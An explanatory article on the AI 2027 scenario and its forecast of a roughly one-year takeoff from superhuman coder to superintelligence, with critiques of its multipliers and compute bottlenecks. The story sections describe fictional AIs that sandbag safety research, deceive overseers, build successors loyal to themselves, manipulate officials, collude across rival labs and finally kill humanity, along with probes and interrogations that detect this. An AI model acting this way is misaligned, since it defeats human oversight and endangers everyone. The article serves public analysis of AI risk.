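# The AI 2027 takeoff forecast: from superhuman coder to superintelligence in about a year

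## The AI 2027 scenario, its milestones and its two endings

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a forecast of the near future of artificial intelligence, written as a story. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published it online on 3 April 2025. The story runs from mid-2025 to 2030 and centers on a few months of 2027, when a fictional American company builds a superhuman coder, an AI that can do all the coding in AI research, and uses it to develop better AI. By December the company has a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best human at every cognitive task. Forecasters call this kind of transition a takeoff, and in this forecast the one from superhuman coder to superintelligence lasts about a year.

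Five people wrote the scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher whose 2021 scenario for the years to 2026 had held up unusually well. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student, handled computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. Work began in early 2024, and they drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said they wrote it because plenty of people said that AI might take over, but hardly anyone had described from start to finish how that could happen in a way the group found plausible. A concrete story gives critics a particular step to reject and reaches people who would never read a technical forecast. Vice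 President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

AI 2027 came with research supplements on timelines, takeoff, computing power, security and the goals AIs might have. The story's takeoff was mostly not written to fit dates calculated beforehand. Lifland told AXRP that the computing figures went more or less straight into the story, but the takeoff forecast came late, and making the story's takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow would have meant a great deal of rewriting, so the team changed little. The forecast helped them space the milestones relative to one another, but they did not copy it exactly into the story, and otherwise it mainly served to explain their reasoning. Because the same people's judgement shaped both the plot and the calculation, the agreement between them is weak evidence for either.

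The 2027 in the title was the authors' mode, the single most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later, as is usual when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland gave the medians at publication for artificial general intelligence (AI that broadly matches human experts) as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for himself. Alexander, in the launch post *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which describes the whole path from 2025. The authors call the pace within 2027 roughly their median guess, and think a pace up to five times slower or faster is plausible. A reader can therefore think the start date is much too early and still agree with them about takeoff.

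### Four milestones and one multiplier

In the takeoff supplement, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, mark out the period with four milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the race ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | The coding in AI research, as well as the best human coder, but faster and in many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The whole job of the best human AI researcher, faster and in many copies | August 2027 |
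| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | December 2027 |

The definition quantifies "faster" and "many copies". A company has an SC when 5% of its computing power would be enough to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. A company with 1,000 researchers could then run 30,000 agents, each doing in a day what its best coder does in a month. Together they would do 900 times as much coding as 1,000 copies of the best coder, which is far more than would be needed to replace the company's programmers.

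Coding here means building and running experiments. It excludes research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and interpreting their results. An SC has some research taste but may have less than the best humans. An SAR has at least as much as they do, and it meets the same two conditions, 30 times the numbers and 30 times the speed, across a researcher's whole job. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow that the first SC might already be an SAR if coding is the last skill that AI acquires.

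The AI 2027 takeoff forecast requires an SIAR to be twice as far above the company's best researcher, on a logarithmic scale, as that researcher is above the company's median researcher. If the best researcher's thinking were worth four times the median researcher's, an SIAR's would be worth sixteen times the best researcher's. For ASI, the forecast applies much the same test to every kind of cognitive work, but compares the AI with the best and median professionals in the whole field instead of at one company.

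AI 2027 links its milestones to dates through the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than it would with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 5, one week with AI brings as much progress as five weeks without it. In this comparison, neither side can add much computing power, and the side without AI help cannot use any AI from after 2024. The multiplier covers all the time research takes, including the wait for experiments to finish, so an AI that writes code 100 times faster does not produce a multiplier of 100.

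The multiplier measures relative speed, not how much is left to discover. As an example, *AI 2027* supposes that the cost of training a model of a given quality has been halving every year, and that AI then raises the multiplier to 100. The cost would then halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five or ten times before research ran into diminishing returns and hard limits. The multiplier also covers only software, which *AI 2027* credits with about half of ordinary AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, and faster research doesn't make chips arrive sooner. *AI 2027* therefore estimates that at a multiplier of 10, AI as a whole advances only about five times as fast as before.

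### The story up to the vote

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands in for whichever laboratory is leading, with rivals three to nine months behind. In late 2025 OpenBrain is building the largest datacentres in the world and training a model, Agent-1, to be especially good at AI research. By early 2026 the AI research multiplier is 1.5, meaning that OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI help. Agent-1 solves well-specified coding problems quickly but does poorly on long tasks. During 2026 China's government brings the country's AI researchers into a collective around one company, DeepCent, which has far less computing power than OpenBrain and is about six months behind.

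In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of software progress. The company keeps it in-house. In February Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, turning a comfortable American lead into a close race.

Takeoff starts in March, when OpenBrain, with thousands of copies of Agent-2 at work, makes two advances. The first lets a model reason in long strings of numbers, which carry more information than written words but which humans cannot read. The second lets a model use a great deal of computing power to solve a hard problem, trains its successor to reach the same answer with less, and repeats the process. These advances produce Agent-3, the superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed. The resulting multiplier is only 4 (the supplement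 puts it at 5 for a superhuman coder), because coding is no longer the bottleneck in research.

By June the multiplier is 10, about a year of software progress every month, and most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute anything useful. A few still add research taste, and they wake each morning to another week's worth of progress. By August OpenBrain's multiplier is 25 and DeepCent's is 10. AI 2027 dates the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to that month, although the system that fits the description, Agent-4, first appears in the September chapter. One copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies run at about 50 times human speed. The multiplier reaches 50, and it would be higher if the copies did not have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

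Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning that its goals are not the ones its makers intended. AI 2027 attributes this to training, which rewarded success at difficult tasks but rewarded honesty only where the graders could tell an honest answer from one that merely looked honest. Earlier models had the same fault in milder forms, but Agent-4 is the first to work against the company deliberately. It plans to stay inside the company, remain useful and build a successor loyal to itself. Lifland defends this plot choice by arguing that an escaped AI would have few chips and would soon fall behind the AIs still inside the companies.

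OpenBrain finds some evidence that Agent-4 is deceiving it. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research, which suggests that Agent-4 was doing it badly on purpose. Probes of the network's internal activity also repeatedly detect thoughts of deception and takeover, but the probes give false alarms, so none of this is proof. In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a joint Oversight Committee with the company. The committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is two months behind. The vote is 6–4, and the reader chooses which side wins.

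### The race ending

The committee votes to carry on. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to have one goal, which is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 arrives in November and is superb at office politics and lobbying, so the company and the government hand it more and more decisions. According to AI 2027, by the end of December humans have probably had their last plausible chance of control.

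In 2028 the United States and China open special zones where AIs direct the building of factories and robots, and by the end of that year the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries' AIs broker a peace deal under which both governments replace their systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The deal is a sham because both AIs are misaligned and have built Consensus-1 to pursue a compromise between their own goals. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons and uses drones to hunt down the survivors.

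Lifland told AXRP that a superintelligence would wait that long because it loses little by waiting and would first make sure that its industry can run without people. The authors did not feel strongly about the exact date, and they were not sure that extinction would happen at all. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below one half, and recalls that many of the authors were close to one half when they wrote. They were more confident about the point of no return in late 2027, when takeoff settles the outcome two and a half years before the killing.

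### The slowdown ending

In this ending, the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside safety researchers. The researchers question isolated copies about the same past work, and the copies contradict one another because they cannot coordinate their answers. This gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is also misaligned, but it has to reason in written English that people can read, so it cannot plot without someone noticing.

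Keeping Safer-1's reasoning readable makes it less capable. Its multiplier is 20, whereas Agent-4 had reached 70, and by December DeepCent has caught up with OpenBrain. OpenBrain regains the lead because the President has forced the other American laboratories to sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. Safer-2, in January 2028, is both readable and aligned. Safer-3 follows in February with a multiplier of 200, compared with DeepCent's 150, and by April OpenBrain has Safer-4, a superintelligence.

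DeepCent, with less safety expertise and no time to spare, has meanwhile built a misaligned AI. In July that AI secretly offers to betray China in a deal with Safer-4, in return for a share of the resources of space. The two AIs agree on terms and give the Chinese government a decoy treaty, while Safer-4 reports the real one to the White House. There is no war, people get rich, and around 2030 an AI-assisted coup brings down the Chinese Communist Party. The Oversight Committee controls the AIs, and AI 2027 leaves open whether its members ever give up that power.

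### Why a few months decide both endings

By the dates in AI 2027, takeoff lasts nine months in the race ending and thirteen in the slowdown ending, so the vote that decides whether humanity survives changes the length of takeoff by four months.

OpenBrain has little time for caution because any delay reduces its two-month lead over DeepCent. At a research multiplier of 50, two months produces about eight years of progress at the human pace, but people still have only two months to read reports and argue about them. They are already behind, since a day of Agent-3's work takes humans several days to check. A slower takeoff would not by itself widen OpenBrain's lead, but it would leave more time between a warning and the next, more dangerous system. Agent-5 follows Agent-4 by about two months. At the slow end of AI 2027's range, where takeoff is five times slower, that interval would be closer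 to ten months.

The lead is a guess and may be too large. AI 2027 has one clear leader because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the authors began writing. Lifland now expects a closer race, which would leave the leader less time for safety work.

Even with the lead the authors gave it, the slowdown ending depends on luck. The new safety methods work on the first serious attempt, but nobody can be sure they worked because AIs wrote most of the tests. The authors concede that the technical assumptions are optimistic and say they would not recommend either path. Lifland told AXRP that they included a second ending partly to see what success would look like if they assumed it, and where it would diverge from failure. They also worried that offering only one ending, especially extinction, would make them look more certain than they were.

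Lifland said the team tried for a while to write a good ending that would hold up even if two or three months were too short to solve alignment. They had "trouble writing anything that seemed realistic", because a long slowdown needed geopolitical assumptions they could not believe. In July 2026, the same group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing laboratories to be more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries, Axios reported.

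## How much each milestone is supposed to speed up AI research

AI 2027's takeoff takes about a year only because each new AI speeds up the research that produces the next one. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the progress multiplier at 5 for a superhuman coder (SC), 25 for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and 2,000 for artificial superintelligence (ASI). None of these AIs existed to be measured, so they based their estimates on guesses about how research is organized and on a few small, informal surveys.

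### The superhuman coder: 5

AI researchers choose an experiment, write the code, run it on the company's chips, interpret the result and choose again. A superhuman coder mainly speeds up the coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that its speed, skill and many copies would together make coding about 100 times faster. The other steps would go at nearly their old speed.

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect most of the fivefold speedup to come from using cheap, fast coding to get more research out of the same chips. If time saved on coding were the only benefit, coding would have to fill about 81% of the research loop to produce that speedup.

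| Effect of the superhuman coder | Estimated speedup |
|---|---|
| Flexible prioritization: putting all the chips on the most urgent project | 1.5 to 3 |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 |
| Less waste from bugs and from runs that go on too long | 1.2 to 2 |
| Fancier experiments that test more at once | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Lack of diversity: copies of one AI share blind spots | 0.8 to 1 |

Flexible prioritization is the largest effect. Suppose a company gives its best team 20% of its chips. Today, giving that team all the chips might make it only 1.5 times as fast, because the extra chips would be of little use while the team wrote code. With a superhuman coder (SC), the next experiment would be ready almost at once, so the team could go about five times as fast. The company could then move the chips to the next urgent project. An SC could also check each experiment for bugs before it ran, watch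 it overnight and stop it once the answer was clear.

Multiplying the middles of these ranges gives about 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 5 and call it a guess. The calculation leaves out any help the superhuman coder might give in choosing experiments, and including that would raise the figure. But the same method gives an implausibly high answer for the next milestone.

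### The superhuman AI researcher: 25

When Kokotajlo and Lifland extend their list of effects to cover a researcher's whole job, they get a multiplier of 417. They reject that as too high and rely on two other methods, which give 26 and 24.

Multiplying many separate guesses seems to inflate the answer. In March 2024, researchers working on an earlier report asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies how much faster AI would progress if each employee had 30 AI copies working at 30 times human speed. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times, with a typical value of about 5. They also estimated the separate effects, such as catching bugs and choosing better experiments, and multiplying those estimates gave about 14. If the product of the effects listed for the superhuman coder (SC) is too high by the same ratio, the SC's multiplier should be about 2. The SC's list is shorter,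 though, so the error is probably smaller.

The method that gives 26 starts with a thought experiment in which a company replaces every researcher with a digital copy who works 30 times as fast. The company still has the same chips, so each copy has a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of work as the researcher it replaced. To estimate how much this would slow the copies down, Kokotajlo and Lifland polled AI safety researchers on Slack, and six replied. The median answer was that with a tenth of their computing power they would work at 60% of their normal speed.

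Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40%, because research at the leading companies needs more computing power. They base this partly on an informal Twitter poll, with 185 votes, about how much faster people would progress with ten times the computing power. The typical answer was higher than the Slack group's, which suggested that the group's work depended less on computing power than most.

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast then extends the 40% from a tenfold cut to a thirtyfold one, using the formula 0.4^(log 30 / log 10). It lists the result as 0.22, and 30 × 0.22 is roughly 7. The correct result is 0.26, which would make the product nearly 8.

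The forecast then adjusts the factor of 7 in three ways. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies progress by 3, a figure Kokotajlo and Lifland reached by brainstorming what the extra workers could do. Making every researcher as good as the company's best multiplies it by another 2.5, which brings the total to 7 × 3 × 2.5, or about 52. But copies of the same AI would share blind spots, so the forecast applies a multiplier between 0.25 and 0.95, which roughly halves the total to 26. The 90% interval is 8 to 139.

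Correcting the arithmetic slip raises the answer only from 26 to about 28. The choice of 40% matters far more. The answer would have been about 50 with the Slack group's own median of 60%, and about 10 with the 20% that one respondent gave.

The method that gives 24 starts with the five employees' direct answer of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland double it because the question covered all AI progress, and only about half of that comes from software. They then multiply by 2.5 because every superhuman AI researcher (SAR) matches the best human researcher.

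The forecasters were surprised that the two methods agreed so closely, and chose 25. But the methods are not independent, because both use the same 2.5. Only one includes a discount for lack of diversity, and the other needs it too. The five employees had imagined copies of everyone at their company, so replacing those with copies of the best researcher reduces diversity. The same discount would cut 24 to about 12.

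### The two superintelligences: 250 and 2,000

The figure of 2.5 comes from a survey that Kokotajlo and Lifland ran between November 2024 and March 2025. They asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, higher than the 4 they had expected. Because a real company already has some excellent people, they assumed that raising everyone to the top level would bring half of this gain on a logarithmic scale, so they took the square root, 2.5.

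The median answer for research taste alone, leaving out engineering skill, was 3.25. An SIAR is defined as two such gaps above an SAR, so its multiplier is 25 × 3.25 × 3.25, or about 264, which the forecast rounds to 250. Using research taste alone was cautious, because the full 6.25 would have given a multiplier of nearly 1,000.

The less cautious assumption is that each of two further steps above the best human would be worth as much as the step from median to best. Nobody has seen a researcher at that level, and Kokotajlo and Lifland compare their own position to that of a caveman who wades into the sea and wonders how deep it gets miles from shore. They argue that research taste shows no sign of levelling off at the top of the human range. They think the median researcher at a leading company has at least 3 times, and possibly 10 times, the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide,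 and the best are about 3 times better again. It would be a strange coincidence if the best person alive were also the best possible researcher, which is a good reason to expect some room above humans but weak evidence for a factor of ten.

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast estimates that the gain in research skill from SIAR to ASI is 1.25 times the gain from SAR to SIAR. If the SAR-to-SIAR gain speeds up research by a factor of 10, the next gain would speed it up by a factor of about 18. The forecast lowers this to 8 to allow for diminishing returns to research. Multiplying SIAR's 250 by 8 gives 2,000 for ASI. Little time went into estimating the upper limit, because the story would go much the same if the multiplier stopped at 1,000.

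The SIAR's multiplier of 250 therefore depends heavily on eight people, whose answers supply a factor of about 26 (2.5 × 3.25 × 3.25). If they had put the best researchers at only twice the median overall, and 1.5 times on taste, the multiplier would be about 30. The eight were also friends of the forecasters and may have shared their views. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the polls on computing power "better than nothing".

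### Amdahl's law

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If a tenth of the work still takes as long as before, the whole job can never go more than ten times as fast. A 250-fold speedup is possible only if the work that can't be sped up originally took no more than about ten minutes of a 40-hour week, and a 2,000-fold speedup only if it took little more than one minute.

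Steve Newman, who writes the newsletter Second Thoughts, applied Amdahl's law to the whole forecast in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. He points out that AI research also includes cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety. Some of these tasks will be harder to automate than others, and the slow ones will delay the rest.

Kokotajlo and Lifland tried to answer this objection in advance. They imagine an AI that is superb at choosing experiments but can't help carry them out, and they suppose that carrying them out takes half of researchers' time. By Amdahl's law, such an AI could at most double the pace of the work. But if researchers learned ten times as much from each experiment it chose, progress would be ten times as fast even though no experiment finished sooner.

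Newman replies that this works only if progress is the product of the number of experiments and their quality. Research involves dozens of activities, he argues, and being brilliant at one cannot always make up for being slow at another. He adds that Amdahl's law often starts to limit gains at speedups as small as 2, so a forecast of 2,000 is "pricing to perfection". He also expects the ability to choose better experiments, an advanced skill, to arrive well after the ability to carry them out.

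In the discussion below the article, Newman conceded that much of his argument rested on a misunderstanding of the milestones. An SAR by definition matches the best humans at everything researchers do, so it leaves no research task that only people can do. This answers the objection to the later multipliers, but an AI that broad is harder to build than the name "AI researcher" suggests, so Newman's doubts apply instead to how long it takes to build one. They also still apply to the SC, because people make most of the choices at that stage.

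Newman notes in a later Second Thoughts article, *When Decades Become Days*, that engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code. Even automating 80% of their work, he argues, would fall far short of a fivefold speedup, because progress also needs chips and data. He also tries to imagine how a superintelligence could reach the 2,500-fold speedup he takes from the scenario. It might choose experiments 10 times better, learn 5 times as much from each, avoid the bugs that waste half of them, and run each on a twenty-fifth of the computing power. Those gains multiply to 2,500, but any one of them would be remarkable.

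Some lessons may be impossible to learn in a laboratory. Newman gives the example of the self-driving car company Waymo, which rented a parking lot in San Francisco and found that its idle cars honked at one another in the middle of the night. Nobody had foreseen this, and it emerged only when many cars used the lot. An AI that must become superhuman at every kind of work within months would have little time for such discoveries. This objection applies most strongly to the last step, from SIAR to ASI, where the AI has to excel outside research.

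### The limit set by computing power

Even an AI that can do every research task needs chips to test its ideas. Ege Erdil, who used to help run the research group Epoch AI and now works at Google DeepMind, is the best-known critic to make this argument. Epoch AI stated the objection in economic terms. Tom Davidson, who thinks a software-driven intelligence explosion is plausible, examined it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

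The argument uses the CES production function, a standard formula for how two inputs combine to produce an output:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power, L is research labour, and α, which Davidson sets at one half, is the weight on computing power. The exponent ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is below zero, progress needs both inputs. If K stays fixed at 1 and L grows without limit, Y approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ). With ρ at −0.2, even unlimited superintelligent labour could not speed progress up more than 32-fold. In American manufacturing, Epoch AI's example, ρ is about −0.4 and the ceiling is about 6.

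A ceiling of 32 allows the SAR's multiplier of 25 but rules out multipliers of 250 and 2,000. A multiplier of 250 requires ρ to be closer to zero than about −0.13, and 2,000 requires it to be closer than about −0.09. The speedup also approaches the ceiling slowly as labour increases. With ρ at −0.2, 900 times as much labour (30 times the workers at 30 times the speed) gives a speedup of only about 10.

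Davidson doubts that such estimates apply to AI research. They come from other industries, where the ratio of labour to capital varied by perhaps a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of more workers, but not of smarter or faster ones. Most also cover short periods, and over longer ones businesses find new ways of working that use whatever is plentiful. Fast AIs might reorganize research in this way within days or weeks.

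Davidson's most persuasive reason is that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. A critic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that chips limit how many of those a company can run. But training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The number of near-frontier experiments has therefore fallen over the past decade, yet Davidson sees no matching slowdown in algorithmic progress.

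Davidson also reasons that a ceiling below 10 seems implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible, given the many ways abundant labour could improve experiments. This supports AI 2027 less than it appears to, because he relies partly on conversations with AI researchers, refers readers to Kokotajlo and Lifland's own forecast, and cites their survey of eight respondents for the value of smarter workers.

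Davidson concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0. At the lower end of that range, the SIAR's multiplier is unattainable. Forethought reports that he tentatively puts the odds of an intelligence explosion despite the limits on computing power at 10% to 40%. An explosion here means at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on the same hardware.

Other models put no ceiling on the speedup. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses one by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, enough labour can produce any speedup, but a 250-fold speedup with fixed computing power takes about 23,000 times the labour. Whether a 250-fold speedup is impossible or just very demanding depends on the formula, and nobody has data from anywhere near that range.

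A related worry is that some algorithms help large models much more than small ones. Some apparent software progress may therefore come from larger training runs, and that part would stop if computing power stayed fixed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this counts against an explosion but thinks the effect is small because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months.

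Anthropic's experience partly supports both sides. In *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in AI capability to better algorithms, not only to more computing power. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Yet McCandlish also calls computing power an important foundation of AI research. These statements are compatible because AI can improve a great deal without much larger training runs, as the forecast requires, while the search for those improvements uses up computing power, as Erdil and Epoch AI stress.

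In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a podcast discussion with Kokotajlo published in November, Erdil put the chance of a software-driven explosion over the next three years at 10% to 20%. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, whereas Patel's 2025 interview with him and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu opened under the heading "AGI will take another 3 decades". He still thinks the evidence is too limited to give high odds to a feedback loop that runs for many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out.

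## How the forecast reaches superintelligence in about a year

The length of takeoff depends on how much research is needed and how fast it gets done. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the amount of research in human-only time, the years that human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI help. Their central estimates are 4 years from superhuman coder (SC) to superhuman AI researcher (SAR), 19 from there to superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), and 95 from there to artificial superintelligence (ASI). In the forecast, these 118 years of research take less than a year because AI multiplies the speed of research by 5 at the start and by 2,000 at the end.

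### The human-only times

Kokotajlo and Lifland ask how long a company that has just trained a superhuman coder (SC) would take to build a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) if nobody could use the SC for research. They assume that the human staff stays the same size, no new chips arrive, and no training run uses more computing power than the SC's did. They split the answer according to what the SC still lacks.

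| What separates the SC from an SAR | Chance | Human-only time (80% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | 0 years |
| Skills that need new training tasks, but no more computing power | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) |
| Skills that need much more computing power to train | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |
| A scientific problem | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |

The 15% reflects how poorly people predict which skills will be hard to automate. If the first SC lacks some of a researcher's skills, engineers might have to build new training tasks, such as managing a team of SCs or predicting an experiment's result before it runs. If those tasks simulate research projects that last years instead of months, training on them could cost too much until algorithms improve. The scientific problem might be that research requires learning from little data, or that research is harder to grade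 than code, which a computer can test. Kokotajlo and Lifland merge the last three cases into one distribution with a median of 4 years.

For the step from superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), the AI 2027 takeoff forecast uses a formula that assumes an AI's research skill is multiplied by the same amount each time the total research done so far doubles. An SIAR is defined as twice as far above the best human researcher as the best is above the median. Going from an SAR to an SIAR should therefore take twice as many doublings as going from an AI that matches the median researcher to an SAR.

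Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that companies will have done about 10 years' worth of research, at the 2025 pace, when AI matches the median researcher, and that people would need another 5 to reach an SAR. The total would grow from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5. An SIAR then requires a further factor of 1.5 squared:

15 × 1.5² − 15 ≈ 19 years

Squaring makes the result very sensitive to the 5-year estimate, which has an 80% range of 1 to 25 years. The step to SIAR would take 2.3 years if the estimate were 1 year, and nearly 400 years if it were 25.

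The last step uses the same method. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this jump is 1.25 times the size of the previous one, then raise that to 1.5 to allow for worsening returns. With their central inputs the formula gives about 80 years, and their simulation, which draws each input from a range, has a median of 95. Of the 1.25, only about 0.5 is for extending from AI research to every other kind of cognitive work, a small allowance that they base on expecting most of the skills to transfer.

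Lifland said on the AXRP podcast that the estimates of how long each milestone would take with only humans doing the research are probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. Kokotajlo supplied some of the ideas for these estimates, and Lifland roughly extrapolated them to the later milestones.

### From human years to calendar months

Dividing 4 years by the SC's multiplier of 5 gives 0.8 years, but the AI keeps improving along the way. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore let the multiplier rise smoothly from each milestone's value to the next, and ran a simulation. They did not publish a formula for the result, but it is easy to reconstruct one. If the multiplier grows exponentially from a to b over H human-only years, then

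calendar time = (H / a) × (1 − a/b) / ln(b/a)

| Step | Human-only years | Multiplier | Reconstructed time | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

The reconstruction leaves out the 15% chance that the first step takes no time. Including that chance lowers 0.40 to about 0.34, which fits the published figure. The first step is the one humans would finish fastest without AI, but it takes up almost half the calendar time because research is slowest at the start.

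The published medians for the steps add up to about nine months, which would put ASI in December 2027, as in the story's race ending. The forecast's median is April 2028. The dates differ because the medians of skewed distributions do not add up to the median of the total. If two tasks are each equally likely to take 1, 2 or 9 months, the median for each is 2 months, but the median for doing one after the other is 10, because there is a better-than-even chance that at least one takes 9. The steps in the forecast are correlated, which weakens this effect but does not remove it.

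The forecast's middle estimate is about a year, but if a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. In the slowest tenth of cases, the last step alone would take human researchers a million years or more. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that figure is probably too high, but they can imagine software progress slowing dramatically if nobody adds chips.

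### What would make it slower

The same formula shows which assumptions matter most.

| Change to the central estimates | SC to ASI |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.9 years |
| The multiplier never exceeds 250 | 1.1 years |
| The multiplier rises only when the next milestone arrives | 1.9 years |
| People need 10 years, not 5, to get from median researcher to SAR | 2.3 years |
| The multiplier never exceeds 30 | 4.3 years |

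The multiplier of 2,000 for ASI is the most speculative, but changing it would barely affect the length of the takeoff. A ceiling near 30, which the economic argument about scarce computing power makes possible, would lengthen it considerably. If the multiplier rises from 25 to 30 during the second step and then stays there, the last step alone takes more than three years. The forecast also assumes that the multiplier rises smoothly between milestones, which shortens the takeoff by about a year. That assumption is reasonable, since an AI halfway to SAR should be more useful than an SC, but nobody knows how much more.

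Replacing 5 years with 10 is a modest change, well inside Kokotajlo and Lifland's range, but it raises the second step from 19 human-only years to 60 and the third to about 560. The table keeps the first step at 4 years, although that step would probably be longer too if people needed 10 years instead of 5.

Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that their simulation leaves out two things. It holds computing power fixed, although a real company would keep adding chips, and this makes their takeoff too slow. It also ignores uncertainty in the multipliers, always using 25 for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) despite the wide interval around that figure. The range from 2027 to after 2100 therefore omits a large source of uncertainty.

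The AI 2027 takeoff forecast also includes estimates from professional forecasters at FutureSearch. Four of them gave a combined median of 0.55 years from superhuman coder (SC) to superhuman AI researcher (SAR), and three gave 1 year from SAR to superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). The main forecast gives 0.3 years for each step. For the second step, the FutureSearch group thought humans working without AI would need 11.5 years, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of 19. Doing that work in 1 year implies that AI speeds up research by an average factor of roughly 11, less than half the speedup the main forecast gives an SAR on its first day. So the disagreement seems to be mainly about how much AI would speed up research.

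The group estimated the second step assuming that an SAR arrives in 2027. Schwarz's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* puts the group's median for superhuman coding alone at 2033. The estimate therefore describes a world where AI has already advanced much faster than the group expected, and its members might expect a slower takeoff in the world they think more likely.

### Does progress speed itself up?

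Better AI does more research, but the remaining discoveries get harder. The number r shows which effect is stronger. It is how many times research output doubles each time the total research done so far doubles.

If r is 2, doubling output requires 1.41 times as much accumulated research. Each doubling therefore needs 1.41 times as much new research as the one before, but the work goes twice as fast, so it takes 0.71 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, so doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1.

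Kokotajlo and Lifland put r at about 4. Davidson's best guess in 2022 was 2, and he later lowered it to 1.2. Erdil and Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, argued that r is probably near or below 1 after allowing for the computing power and data that research needs. If r started above 1, they expected it to fall below 1 before software became ten times more efficient.

In the reconstruction, the multiplier's first doubling after an SAR arrives, from 25 to 50, takes two months. Keeping that time fixed shows how r affects the rest of the multiplier's growth to 2,000.

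| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | SAR to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.59 | 5 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 9 to 10 months |
| 1 | 1 | 13 months |

These differences are smaller than one might expect from the debate over r, because only about six doublings separate 25 from 2,000. But a lower r would also lengthen the first doubling, and takeoff could stall if r fell well below 1 partway through.

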